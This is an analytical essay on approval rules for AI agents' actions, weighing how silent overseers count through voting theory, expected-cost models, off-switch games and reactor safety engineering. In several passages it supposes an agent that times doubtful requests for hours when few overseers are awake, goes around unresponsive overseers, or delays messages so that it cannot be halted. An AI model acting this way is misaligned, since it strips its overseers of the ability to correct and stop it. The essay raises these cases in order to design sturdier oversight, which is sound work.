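*Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* (Maniquet and Morelli, 2013) compares the two quorums as ways of protecting the status quo. In its main model, the electorate is large, voters act strategically, voting takes no time or effort, and indifferent people abstain. Everyone knows what share of the electorate is on each side, but the number of people able to vote on the day is random.

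Under a participation quorum, an opponent's vote can either block a reform or help it pass. If the quorum is met and the reform leads by one vote, a no vote creates a tie and preserves the status quo. If turnout is one short of the quorum and the reform is ahead, a no vote completes the quorum and the reform passes. Whether an opponent should vote or stay home depends on which situation is more likely. When all the other opponents stay home, a no vote can only help the reform pass, so staying home is the best response. A boycott by opponents is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that no voter can do better by changing course alone.

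Boycotts can lead to two kinds of error. In the first, as in the opening example, opponents block a reform that would have won, because its supporters can't reach the quorum without them. In the second, a reform passes that would have lost if everyone had voted. Suppose a panel of nine has a participation quorum of four, and four overseers favour an action while five oppose it. The opponents all stay silent, hoping that at least one supporter will be missing. All four supporters vote, and the action is approved by four to nothing instead of being rejected by five to four. Maniquet and Morelli find this second error most plausible when the reform's expected support is only slightly above the quorum.

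Neither boycott makes sense under an approval quorum, because voting no can only help the opponents. Maniquet and Morelli conclude that a designer should prefer an approval quorum even if the aim is to ensure that enough people have a clear view. With the same threshold, an approval quorum gives the result this designer wants in more situations than a participation quorum.

The advantage comes entirely from preventing the second error. In the first error, supporters can't reach the participation quorum by themselves, so they can't reach an approval quorum of the same size either. On the opening panel, an approval quorum of six would block the action, just as the participation quorum of six did. The action ran in the earlier comparison because the approval quorum was only four. So a company that changes the type of quorum also needs to reconsider the number.

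The second error also requires both sides to be larger than the quorum, which can't happen when the quorum is half the electorate or more. In that case, the approval quorum is only as good as the participation quorum. A designer might also reject the standard behind the comparison, which requires every equilibrium to give the right result. When the second error can occur, there is another equilibrium in which the opponents vote and win. A designer who is confident that the opponents would vote has less reason to switch to an approval quorum.

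Maniquet and Morelli extend the result to voters who don't know whether the reform is good. Under an approval quorum, uninformed voters can abstain just often enough to let informed voters decide. In one example, the quorum is 20% of the electorate, 10% always support the reform, 5% know whether it is good and 40% don't know. If each uninformed voter votes yes with probability 0.2, the reform gets 23% when it is good and 18% when it is bad, so it meets the quorum only when it is good. Nine overseers seem unlikely to coordinate like this at work.

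### How a quorum can help an action pass

Aguiar-Conraria and Magalhães (2010), in *How quorum rules distort referendum outcomes*, also find that a quorum can work against the status quo. They use a pivotal-voter model, in which people weigh the time and effort of voting against the chance that their vote will decide the result. In this model, quorum rules can favour minorities, reduce turnout and compromise the secrecy of the ballot. If all opponents boycott a vote, for example, anyone who turns up is probably a supporter.

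*The mathematics of the pivotal voter model with quorum requirements*, an appendix to a laboratory study, works out the model for groups of nine. If each voter has a one-in-three chance of favouring change and there is no quorum, supporters vote 88% of the time and opponents 70%. At those rates, with ties settled by a coin toss, change wins about 27% of the time.

A participation quorum of four creates several equilibria. In one, every supporter votes and every opponent stays away, so change wins whenever the group has at least four supporters. This happens about 35% of the time, although supporters are a majority only 14% of the time. In another equilibrium, nobody votes and change never wins. Whether the quorum protects the status quo therefore depends on what voters expect each other to do, which the model doesn't determine.

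With an approval quorum of three, the same model also has equilibria in which opponents stay away because voting is a burden and may achieve nothing. These equilibria tend to disappear when voters in the model can make mistakes, but the main boycott equilibrium under a participation quorum remains. Experiments and referendum records provide more direct tests.

Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, show how much Maniquet and Morelli's conclusion depends on the assumption that voting has no cost. They study small groups, including groups of seven and ten, in which every vote has the same cost. Opponents may stay away under either an approval or a participation quorum, and the two often lead to identical behaviour. If the approval quorum is more than half the group, opponents never vote, because meeting the quorum already gives yes a majority and a no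 vote can't change the result.

The same goes for a threshold of five approvals out of nine, where a no vote has the same effect as silence. A company that wants to hear objections has to give a no vote its own effect, such as starting a review or closing the request early.

Vorobyev and colleagues suggest that an approval quorum of about half the group, or no quorum, is most reasonable when support varies from vote to vote. Their measure, like Dougherty and Edward's criteria, leaves out a company's customers. Having no quorum is much harder to justify when an action could destroy customers' records.

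In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda*, Herrera and Mattozzi model organised groups that bring out their supporters. They find that a participation quorum can reduce turnout so much that expected turnout would exceed the required level only if the quorum were not imposed. They also calculate that a quorum should be less than half the target turnout, so a company hoping for six responses would set its quorum below three. Maniquet and Morelli acknowledge that the difference between the two quorums largely disappears in models like Herrera and Mattozzi's, where leaders coordinate the voters.

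### A few named overseers

Some differences between an approval panel and a referendum make strategic absence easier on the panel. A single vote often matters among nine people, which is almost never true among millions. If the approval screen shows four yes votes and one no with five minutes left, an opponent who hasn't voted knows that staying silent will block the action under a quorum of six. Maniquet and Morelli's results rely on large-electorate mathematics that doesn't carry over to nine people, but Pauly's proof holds for a panel of any size.

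A visible count should make the second error rarer. With a quorum of four, the five opponents can watch the fourth yes arrive and then vote no before the deadline. They lose that chance if the software runs the action as soon as the vote reaches a quorum and a majority.

The panel's records may discourage strategic absence, since a manager can ask why the same overseer keeps missing close votes. But a single absence proves little, and if overseers ignore requests as often as the code reviewers did, a few deliberate silences would be hard to spot. The software also records objections, so an overseer reluctant to oppose a manager may still prefer to stay silent.

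Overseers also have less at stake personally than voters in a referendum, and most of them presumably want the panel to make the right decision. But even a well-meaning overseer who believes that an agent is about to delete the wrong database has a strong reason to block it by any means the rule allows, including silence.

A participation quorum can do harm even if nobody behaves strategically. In the opening example, an honest overseer who votes no completes the quorum and causes the action to run. The same happens if the sixth vote is a no from an automated reviewer that correctly identified the request as dangerous.

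A company may still want evidence that enough people have considered a request, which an approval quorum of four doesn't provide if the other five overseers are silent. Laruelle and Valenciano suggest a quorum that requires a minimum number of voters to either vote yes or abstain. It counts more people than approvals alone, and a no vote can't help to meet it.

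## Decision theory: the expected cost of each default

The best way to count silence depends on how often each default lets a harmful action run or blocks a good one, and on how much harm each mistake does. The voting theory above mostly leaves out harm to people who have no vote, such as a company's customers, but a simple probability model can include it.

### Five overseers and a threshold of three

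A company has five overseers and requires three approvals. Each overseer has an 80% chance of answering in time, whatever the others do and whether the action is good or harmful. Those who answer approve 95% of good actions and 20% of harmful ones. The response rate is realistic for code review, where people answered 59% to 90% of invitations in the projects Ruangwan and colleagues studied. The approval rates are illustrative, and real approvers may make more mistakes.

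For a good action, each overseer says yes with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, says no with probability 0.04 and stays silent with probability 0.20. For a harmful action, the probabilities are 0.16, 0.64 and 0.20.

Fail-closed needs at least three yes votes. There are ten ways to choose which three overseers approve, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five. The chance that a good action runs is therefore

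10 × 0.76³ × 0.24² + 5 × 0.76⁴ × 0.24 + 0.76⁵ = 0.907.

Replacing 0.76 with 0.16 and 0.24 with 0.84 gives 0.032 for a harmful action.

Under fail-open, the action runs unless three overseers object. Each overseer objects to a good action with probability 0.04, so three objections are very unlikely. Each overseer fails to object to a harmful action with probability 0.36, and the chance that at least three fail to object, so the action runs, is 0.251.

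Calculating the probability of approval under respondent majority takes one more step, because the number of yes votes needed depends on how many overseers answer. For example, four answer 41% of the time, and the action then needs three yes votes. Weighting each case by its probability gives 0.987 for good actions and 0.055 for harmful ones.

| Rule | Good actions that run | Harmful actions that run |
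|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | 90.7% | 3.2% |
| Respondent majority | 98.7% | 5.5% |
| Fail-open | 99.9% | 25.1% |

### How costly a harmful action must be

Let V be what the company gains when a good action runs instead of being blocked, including any damage that blocking would do. Let L be what it loses when a harmful action runs. If a share g of requests is good, fail-closed beats a looser rule when

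L ÷ V > g ÷ (1 − g) × (extra good actions blocked ÷ extra harmful actions stopped),

where both quantities in the last bracket are shares from the table.

If 99% of requests are good, 10,000 requests include 9,900 good actions and 100 harmful ones. Compared with fail-open, fail-closed blocks about 917 more good actions and stops about 22 more harmful ones, so it is the better rule if a harmful action does more than about 42 times as much harm as a good one does good. Compared with respondent majority, fail-closed blocks 792 more good actions and stops only 2.3 more harmful ones, so the break-even ratio is about 345.

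Of the three rules, fail-open is best when the ratio is below 6.4, respondent majority when it is between 6.4 and 345, and fail-closed when it is above 345. Above about 2,800, even fail-closed does more harm than good, and the company should stop its agents from taking such actions at all.

If a good action is worth $100, fail-closed has a lower expected cost than respondent majority when a harmful action would cost more than about $34,500. Losing a production database could easily cost that much, but restarting the wrong test server wouldn't.

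The ratios depend heavily on the share of requests that are good. The break-even against respondent majority falls from 345 to 31 if only 90% are good, and rises to about 3,500 if 99.9% are. As an agent becomes more reliable, the case for fail-closed gets weaker unless the company also trusts the agent with more dangerous actions.

### What a fixed threshold ignores

In this model, silence is equally likely for good and harmful actions, so only the yes and no votes are evidence about the request. If two overseers approve and three are silent, the chance that the action is harmful falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 2,200. If three approve and two object, it rises to about 1 in 42. Fail-closed blocks the first request and runs the second, although the second is about 50 times as likely to be harmful.

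The model also gives the best weight for each vote. A yes is 4.75 times as likely for a good action as for a harmful one, and a no is 16 times as likely for a harmful action as for a good one. When these ratios are multiplied across the votes, one no cancels about 1.8 yeses. A two-thirds majority of the votes cast is close to this weighting, because it requires two yeses for each no.

The company still needs a minimum number of approvals, which depends on the stakes, and counting silence as a no is a crude way to set one. When nobody objects, two approvals are enough if a harmful action does 1,000 times as much harm as a good action does good, and three are enough if it does 10,000 times as much.

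A rule that counts objections can also be strict. Under the simpler kind of fail-open, in which a single no stops the action, 81.5% of good actions run and only 0.6% of harmful ones. This rule beats fail-closed with three approvals if the cost ratio is above about 350. But it relies heavily on people being there to object, and 25.4% of harmful actions run if the response rate falls to 30%.

### When few overseers answer

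The three main rules also diverge when the response rate drops from 80% to 30%.

| Rule, with 30% responding | Good actions that run | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed | 14.4% | 0.2% |
| Respondent majority | 78.2% | 9.9% |
| Fail-open | more than 99.9% | 90.7% |

On average, only 1.5 of the five overseers now answer. Fail-open blocks an action only if three overseers object, so it now provides almost no oversight. Fail-closed is very safe, but mainly because it blocks nearly everything.

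Respondent majority often leaves the decision to one person, even if the company chose a panel to avoid relying on one person's judgment. Only one overseer answers in 36% of requests, and those requests account for nearly three quarters of the harmful actions that run.

With so many good actions at stake, the break-even between fail-closed and respondent majority rises from 345 to about 650. Raising the response rate would usually be better than arguing about the default. Under respondent majority, raising it from 30% to 80% lets more good actions through and stops more harmful ones.

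### Absences that come together

The calculations so far assume that overseers' absences are independent of one another. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) notes that real abstention is often correlated within voting groups. On an approval panel, a public holiday or a broken messaging system could make every overseer unavailable at once.

In the extreme case, either all five overseers answer, which happens 80% of the time, or none does. The average response rate is still 80%, but fail-closed and respondent majority now give identical results. Both run 79.9% of good actions and 4.6% of harmful ones, while fail-open runs 99.9% of good actions and 24.6% of harmful ones.

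Whether absences are independent or all-or-nothing can reverse the ranking. Suppose the harm from a bad action is 50 times the benefit of a good one. If absences are independent, respondent majority is the best rule and fail-open is the worst. If they are all-or-nothing, fail-open is the best and the other two tie. The break-even ratio of harm to benefit is then 99, because the rules differ only when nobody has answered, and in that case the company knows only that 99 requests in 100 are good.

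Mistakes can be correlated too. If a misleading description fools all five overseers on 20% of harmful requests and none of them on the rest, fail-closed runs 18.8% of harmful actions, compared with 3.2% when mistakes are independent. Respondent majority runs 20.0% and fail-open runs 24.6%, so the choice of default matters much less. Five reviewers built on the same language model could easily share mistakes this way.

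The requester's ability to choose when to ask can favour a fail-closed default. Vermeule cites studies of the US Congress which found that the most important influence on whether members abstained was when in the week and the session a vote was held. An agent that learns when its requests succeed could start sending the doubtful ones at night, even if nobody designed it to.

If 30% of overseers respond when harmful requests arrive and 80% respond when good ones do, the break-even between fail-closed and respondent majority falls from 345 to about 82, and the break-even between fail-closed and fail-open falls from 42 to about 10. Respondent majority performs worst when exactly one overseer is awake, because 20% of harmful actions then run. Under the same condition, fail-closed runs none of them and fail-open runs all of them.

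Timing can also have the opposite effect. If good requests are mostly emergency repairs that arrive at night, and harmful ones arrive during the day, the break-even against respondent majority rises to about 2,750. A company therefore needs separate response rates for good and harmful requests at the times they arrive, because an overall average could lead it to choose the wrong default.

### Raising the threshold

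A company worried about harmful actions might raise M, the number of approvals required, instead of changing how it counts silence. Buchanan and Tullock explained the trade-off in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They considered a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before it acts. Requiring more members to agree lowers the "external costs" that other people's decisions impose on that person, which reach zero at unanimity, but raises "decision-making costs", the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

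Reaching a decision takes much more time and effort as the rule nears unanimity, because each person's consent becomes essential and people can hold out for better terms. Buchanan and Tullock still think a rational person would want something close to unanimity for decisions that could do severe damage, such as changes to property rights. They conclude that a group shouldn't use the same rule for everything. For an AI agent, this suggests requiring more approvals to delete a database than to restart a server.

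Two parts of their argument don't fit an approval panel well. External costs disappear at unanimity only if everyone who could be harmed has a vote, and customers don't have one. Overseers also have less reason to bargain than people dividing up taxes, so the main cost of requiring more approvals is probably that it blocks good actions.

In the five-overseer model, with an 80% response rate and silence counted as a no, the best threshold rises with the cost of a harmful action.

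| Approvals needed | Good actions that run | Harmful actions that run | Best fixed threshold when L ÷ V is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 58.2% | below 3 |
| 2 | 98.7% | 18.3% | 3 to 52 |
| 3 | 90.7% | 3.2% | 52 to about 870 |
| 4 | 65.4% | 0.3% | about 870 to 14,400 |
| 5 | 25.4% | 0.01% | above 14,400 |

Requiring two approvals lets through 98.7% of good actions, the same share as respondent majority, but more than three times as many harmful ones, because objections don't count. A company that finds fail-closed too slow would therefore do better to switch to respondent majority than to lower its threshold to two.

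#### Why the two precautions compound

Raising the approval threshold M and counting silence as a no each block fairly few good actions on their own. If all five overseers always answer, 99.9% of good actions get three approvals and 97.7% get four, so raising the threshold from three to four blocks about two more in every 100. If the threshold stays at three but a fifth of overseers are missing, counting silence as a no blocks about nine more in every 100 than if everyone answered.

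Together, a threshold of four and counting silence as a no block 34 more actions, three times the sum of their separate effects. When everyone on a panel of five answers, four approvals are still possible after one mistaken no. When silence also counts as a no, a panel with one member absent can't approve an action if anyone mistakenly votes no, and the average panel has one absence.

In Vermeule's example, 51 members of a 100-member legislature vote. A two-thirds requirement takes 34 votes if it is based on those voting, but 67 if it is based on all members, which is more than the number present. The US Senate voted 22 to 10 on the Twelfth Amendment, with two senators not recorded. The 22 votes in favor were more than two thirds of the 32 cast but one short of two thirds of all 34 senators.

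#### The 64% result

A group choosing among several options has another reason to require more than a simple majority. One majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A, so every option loses to another. MacIver (2017), in *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, explains that a two-thirds requirement rules out these voting cycles among three options. With N options, the requirement has to be 1 − 1/N, so no fixed level short of unanimity prevents cycles for every number of options.

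Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a much lower level is enough if voters' preferences are sufficiently alike. In their setting, each voter prefers options closer to a personal ideal, and those ideals are spread around a common centre without separate clusters. No rival option can then beat the average voter's ideal with 64% of the vote. The exact limit is 1 − 1/e, about 63.2%.

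The result is about stability, so it doesn't show that 64% is the right level for a yes-or-no decision about safety. It could matter if an agent offers five ways to repair a system and the panel might keep replacing one choice with another. Nine overseers may split into clusters, such as a security team and an operations team, which would break the assumption.

A company that adopts the figure still has to decide whether it means 64% of all members or 64% of those who respond. If silence counts as a no and 80% of members respond, approval by 64% of all members requires a yes from 80% of those who respond. Under this rule, nothing can pass if fewer than 64% of members respond.

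Later work found another drawback of supermajorities. Balasko and Cres (1997), in *The probability of condorcet cycles and super majority rules*, proved that cycles become rarer as the required majority rises. Tovey (1997), in *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules*, found that cycles become rare in the same model at any level above one half, but for a "disappointing reason": the group seldom prefers one option over another by the required margin. A fail-closed panel with a 30% response rate is consistent for a similar reason, since it rarely approves anything.

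Some approval software leaves a request open until enough people agree. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that votes repeatedly until one of two options reaches a supermajority, with a penalty for each delay. The median voter determines the result under simple majority, but voters with more extreme views determine it under a supermajority rule. On an approval panel, this could give the most cautious or the most permissive overseers more influence than the company intended.

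### When less informed overseers should abstain

So far, silence has meant a failure to take part, but abstaining is sometimes the most helpful thing an overseer can do. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) studies elections in which some voters know less than others about a fact that affects everyone. It proves that less informed voters who are otherwise indifferent between the candidates strictly prefer to abstain, even when voting takes no effort or money. Researchers have since tested this prediction in laboratory experiments.

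A vote matters only when it changes the result. If well-informed people mostly vote correctly, an uninformed voter is most likely to change the result by voting against them. That voter should therefore consider what the others probably know in cases where one more vote would decide the result.

A panel has three overseers who judge requests independently. One is a database expert who is right 95% of the time, and the other two are generalists who are each right 60% of the time. If everyone votes, the majority is right 81.6% of the time. If both generalists abstain and the panel uses a simple majority of votes cast, the expert decides alone and the panel is right 95% of the time. Each generalist does better than chance, but their votes make the panel less accurate because together they can outvote the expert.

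The generalists can defer to the expert by abstaining only if abstentions are neutral. With a threshold of two, fail-closed counts their two abstentions as noes and blocks everything the expert approves, while fail-open counts them as yeses and runs everything the expert rejects. Both defaults push the generalists to vote on something they don't understand. This is a strong argument for recording abstention separately from absence and leaving abstainers out of the total.

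The argument assumes that people know who is better informed and that the expert will answer. If the generalists abstain and the expert is on holiday, nobody has judged the request. Overseers may also misjudge their own competence. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) finds that if voters respond strongly enough to the expected margin, the more popular candidate becomes almost certain to win even when voting has costs. According to the paper, making voters feel more pivotal probably would not solve the swing voter's curse, because that problem comes from what voters believe about their own competence. Telling silent overseers that the vote is close may therefore get those who were busy to vote, but is less likely to help those who abstained because they lacked expertise.

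Instead of abstaining, members can delegate their votes. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) shows that uninformed committee members can improve decisions by passing their votes to informed ones, which gives better information more weight. With enough uninformed members, the committee can reach the best possible result. On the three-person panel, if both generalists delegated to the expert, the panel could meet a threshold of two without changing the default. But a company that requires two approvals partly to guard against a stolen account or a careless expert would lose that protection, because one person would control all three votes.

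### What waiting for an answer is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a related problem, in which a robot is unsure whether an action would benefit a human. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Let U be the action's value to the human, where switching the robot off is worth zero. Acting at once is worth the average value of U, written E[U]. If the human knows U and decides rationally, they allow the action only when U is positive, so waiting for their decision is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than the value of acting or switching off, and it is greater than both if U might be positive or negative. A robot whose objective is to benefit the human therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

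The basic game assumes an overseer who answers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human whose choice is random and unrelated to U. Waiting then can't beat the better of acting and stopping, because the response carries no information. An absent overseer is a case of this kind, with the company's default supplying the response. If the overseer answers with probability r, waiting is worth

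r × E[max(U, 0)] + (1 − r) × D,

where D is E[U] under fail-open and zero under fail-closed.

Suppose again that 99% of actions are good and worth 1, while harmful ones are worth −50. Acting at once, without permission, is worth 0.49 on average. With a perfect overseer who answers 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.79 under fail-closed and 0.89 under fail-open. If the overseer answers only 30% of the time, waiting is worth 0.64 under fail-open but only 0.30 under fail-closed, which is less than acting at once.

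A fail-closed scheme with unresponsive overseers can therefore give even a well-meaning agent a reason to go around them. Fail-open removes that incentive, because waiting is then never worse than acting at once if waiting loses nothing and the overseers answer rationally. But fail-open runs unanswered requests, and it is the worse default here once a harmful action does more than 99 times as much harm as a good one does good. At those stakes, the company needs software that the agent can't bypass.

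#### Overseers who make mistakes

Overseers also make mistakes when they do answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less certain and the human's answers track the action's value more closely. If the robot expects the action to be good, absences under a fail-closed rule reduce the first term and increase the second, because they count as refusals but add no information.

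Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the normal distribution and give the human separate chances of error on good and bad actions. Suppose a single overseer has the approval rates used for the panel, 95% and 20%. Under their formula, if that overseer always answers, asking is better than acting at once when the harm from a bad action is more than about six times the benefit of a good one. With an 80% response rate, this threshold stays at about six under fail-open but rises to 28 under fail-closed. With a 30% response rate, the fail-closed threshold is 75.

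In that analysis, a human who errs behaves like someone trying to get the worst outcome. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, call this counterintuitive and instead model people with limited time or limited ability to tell options apart. They note that people under time pressure may choose at random. A short deadline could therefore turn some silences into careless answers, which are harder to handle because the software can't tell them from considered ones.

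#### When the agent knows more than the overseer

The original game also assumes that the human has all the relevant information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) relaxes this assumption in an example about deleting files. The human's computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and the AI has code that works on only one of them. The human knows which system the computer runs, and the AI knows which system its code works on. All four combinations are equally likely.

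| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. A better plan is for the AI to run old-system code at once, since the worst result is a harmless failure, and to wait only with new-system code. Because the AI then asks only about new-system code, the human can infer from a request which code is waiting, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

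Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without reducing the best achievable payoff. When each side knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information can lead the AI to ask less often. In a variant with three system versions, letting the human see the full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but the AI now runs one kind of code without asking. A company that wants human approval for accountability, or because it doubts the agent's goals, shouldn't judge a scheme by the payoff alone. All these results assume that the AI and the human want the same thing, that the human is rational and always answers, and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff.

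#### Games in which the overseer may not look

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models repeated decisions with limited human attention. At each step, the AI chooses to act or ask, and at the same time the human chooses to trust or oversee. If the AI asks and the human trusts, the proposed action runs, so an unexamined request has the same result as under fail-open. Overman and Bayati chose simultaneous moves partly because humans aren't always available to monitor decisions.

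One paper proves that under certain conditions, including a shared incentive structure and a burden on the AI for asking the human, any extra autonomy that benefits the AI can't make the human worse off. In an experiment, safety violations fell when two language models were trained to play the AI and the human on tasks involving software tools. A company can't assume the proof's conditions hold for an agent it hasn't designed to meet them.

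*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot to show that a request can itself be a warning. The robot plans to take an item from a high shelf. The retrieval is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. Only the robot can see the bracket, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken. The expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so an operator who learns nothing from being asked will let the robot proceed.

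In Tong's example, asking reduces the payoff by 100. If the robot expects the operator to approve the request, it has no reason to ask, even when it knows the bracket is broken. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator responds to a request by stopping the retrieval. This understanding raises the expected payoff by 96 compared with never asking.

The default for unanswered requests should therefore depend on why the agent asks. If the robot asks only about broken brackets and nobody answers, fail-open loses 940, including the cost of asking, and fail-closed loses 100. If company policy makes the robot ask before every retrieval, a request is no evidence that the bracket is broken, and the average of 49 still applies. In that case, fail-open is the better default for this robot, though not for one whose accidents cost much more.

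## Engineering practice: timeouts, failed voters and the safe state

Engineers who design chemical plants and nuclear reactors dealt with missing voters, in their case sensors, long before AI agents existed. A plant with only one pressure sensor would keep running through a dangerous build-up if the sensor stuck, and would shut down needlessly if it gave a false alarm. Engineers therefore install several sensors and set how many must indicate danger before the plant shuts down.

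Engineers write "M out of N" as MooN, so in a 2oo3 arrangement any two of three sensors can shut the plant down. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) lists 1oo1, 1oo2, 2oo2 and 2oo3 as the most common arrangements in the process industries. The choice depends on how the equipment fails, how much safety the plant needs and what a needless shutdown would cost.

Because these sensors vote on whether to stop rather than whether to act, they are easier to compare with an approval panel if we treat "keep the plant running" as the action that needs approval. Under 2oo3, the plant keeps running only while at least two sensors report normal conditions. Counting a dead sensor as a vote to shut down is fail-closed, and counting it as a report of normal conditions is fail-open.

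### When one of three sensors fails

If a 2oo3 system counts a dead sensor as a vote to shut down, one vote from either of the other two is enough to trigger a shutdown, so the system has become 1oo2. If it ignores the dead sensor, both of the others must vote to shut down, so it has become 2oo2.

Sometimes the type of fault determines how a failed unit counts. In the switching circuit that GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* analyses, a unit that fails as an open circuit leaves a 1oo2 system, and a unit that fails as a short circuit leaves a 2oo2 system. Engineers can influence which happens by designing a circuit to shut the plant down when it loses power, so that a cut cable counts as a vote to stop.

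Let p be the chance that a sensor misses a real hazard, and s the chance that it reports a hazard when there is none. If the sensors fail independently, a 2oo3 system misses a hazard when at least two sensors miss it, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

The other formulas follow in the same way. The last two columns assume that p is 1% and s is 2%.

| Arrangement | Missed hazard | Needless shutdown | Missed, per 10,000 hazards | Needless, per 10,000 normal checks |
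|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | p² | 2s − s² | 1 | 396 |
| 2oo3 | 3p² − 2p³ | 3s² − 2s³ | 3 | 12 |
| 2oo2 | 2p − p² | s² | 199 | 4 |

Instrumentation Tools' *2oo3 Voting Architecture* gives the same ratios for working systems. 2oo3 misses hazards three times as often as 1oo2 and shuts down needlessly three times as often as 2oo2. When all its sensors are working, 2oo3 is close to the best arrangement for both missed hazards and needless shutdowns.

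It loses that balance when one sensor fails. Counting the failed sensor as a vote to shut down makes needless shutdowns 33 times as common, and ignoring it makes missed hazards 67 times as common. As with the approval panel, which is worse depends on how much harm each error does. Here it also depends on how long the sensor stays broken.

### A time limit on the gap

Rules for nuclear reactors limit that time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Instrumentation*, a set of operating limits, gives operators 12 hours to place a sensor channel that isn't working, or the group of channels it belongs to, in the "tripped" state, where it counts as a vote to shut down.

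An older set of limits from the NRC exempts operators from tripping a dead channel if doing so would cause a full scram, an emergency shutdown of the whole reactor. A needless shutdown loses production and requires a restart, during which people can make mistakes. In lecture slides on safety systems, Lundteigen (2007) describes a stricter strategy in which the plant always shuts down while someone repairs a failed component.

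A company could set a similar time limit for its overseers. If one is missing, the company might rely on the others for a few hours while it looks for a substitute, then count the absence as a vote against any risky action.

This works only for a failure that somebody has noticed. A stuck sensor that always reports normal conditions looks like a working one, and engineers find it only by testing. If sensors fail this way at a rate λ and engineers test them at intervals of τ, the chance that a sensor has failed rises from zero after a test to about λτ just before the next. The average is about λτ ÷ 2, so one such failure every 50 years, with yearly tests, gives the 1% in the table. Testing every six months halves that figure and cuts the rate at which a 2oo3 system misses hazards to about a quarter.

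An overseer who approves everything without reading it is like a stuck sensor of this kind. No default for silence will help, because this overseer always answers. The company could test for this by occasionally sending a harmless dummy request that any careful reader would reject.

Failures with a shared cause limit what any voting scheme can achieve. If 5% of sensor failures in the example affect all three sensors at once, the 2oo3 system misses about 8 hazards in 10,000 instead of 3, and adding more sensors of the same type barely helps.

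### Naming the safe state

All of this assumes that shutting down is safe. Engineers can't design a valve to fail safely without knowing what the valve is for, according to teaching material from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. A valve that closes when it loses power is the wrong choice if the process is safe only when the valve is open.

One plant can need some valves to fail closed and others to fail open. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank that might overfill, fitted with a shutdown valve and an emergency drain valve. If the level gets too high, the safe state is to have the shutdown valve closed and the drain valve open. If every valve failed closed, the liquid would be trapped in the tank.

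Some processes are dangerous to stop. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction ends, so its safe state has the control rods inserted and the cooling pumps running. An aircraft in flight has no safe state with all its engines off.

An approval system that fails closed blocks the request, which is not always safe. Blocking is safe when the situation before the request was safe and the action might make it worse, as with a request to delete a healthy production database.

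### Actions that contain damage

In an earlier example, intruders were copying a database while a fail-closed panel blocked the deletion that would have stopped them. Suppose the agent instead asks to disconnect the affected server from the network, and again too few overseers answer.

Here the safe state is probably "disconnected", because someone can reconnect the server in the morning but can't get the records back. Disconnecting the server by default when the deadline passes makes sense, even though this is formally fail-open.

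A mistaken or malicious agent could describe almost any action as containment, for example by claiming that it needs to delete the records to protect them. The company should therefore decide in advance which actions count as containment, rather than leave it to the requester. Each of these actions should be easy to reverse, and the evidence of damage should come from a source that the agent doesn't control. Even then, false alarms will sometimes take working services offline needlessly.

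Many urgent requests can be split into steps with different approval rules. If intruders are copying a database, the agent could ask to isolate it now and delete it later. If no overseer answered, the isolation could go ahead, but the deletion would still need three approvals. But if the database also supplies information to a hospital ward, cutting it off might be as dangerous as leaving it connected. No default is safe in that case, so the company has to make sure someone answers.

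### Requests to halt an AI system

The same confusion can make an AI system hard to stop. Suppose it also takes votes from three of the five overseers to halt an agent that may be malfunctioning. Two vote to halt, none object and three are silent. Under fail-closed, silence counts against the halt, so the agent keeps running. If the company had instead asked whether the agent may continue, the same default would have stopped it.

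A company that sets its software to deny every unanswered request may never notice that this also denies requests to halt. It would do better to decide what should happen when no one answers, then word the question or set the default to produce that outcome.

There is a good case for letting silence favour a halt. Halting is usually reversible and mostly just loses time. An agent that had reason to avoid being stopped would also gain nothing by delaying messages to its overseers, whereas if silence favoured continuing, every message it blocked would help it keep running.

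But an outsider who can block messages could then stop the agent at will. Halting an agent halfway through moving a database could leave two incomplete copies, and halting one that controls machinery could be physically dangerous. People might also switch the safeguard off if it often halts the agent needlessly, much as too many approval prompts push them towards permissive settings. A halt should therefore bring the system to a state the company has tested, for example by letting the agent finish its current step but start no new ones.

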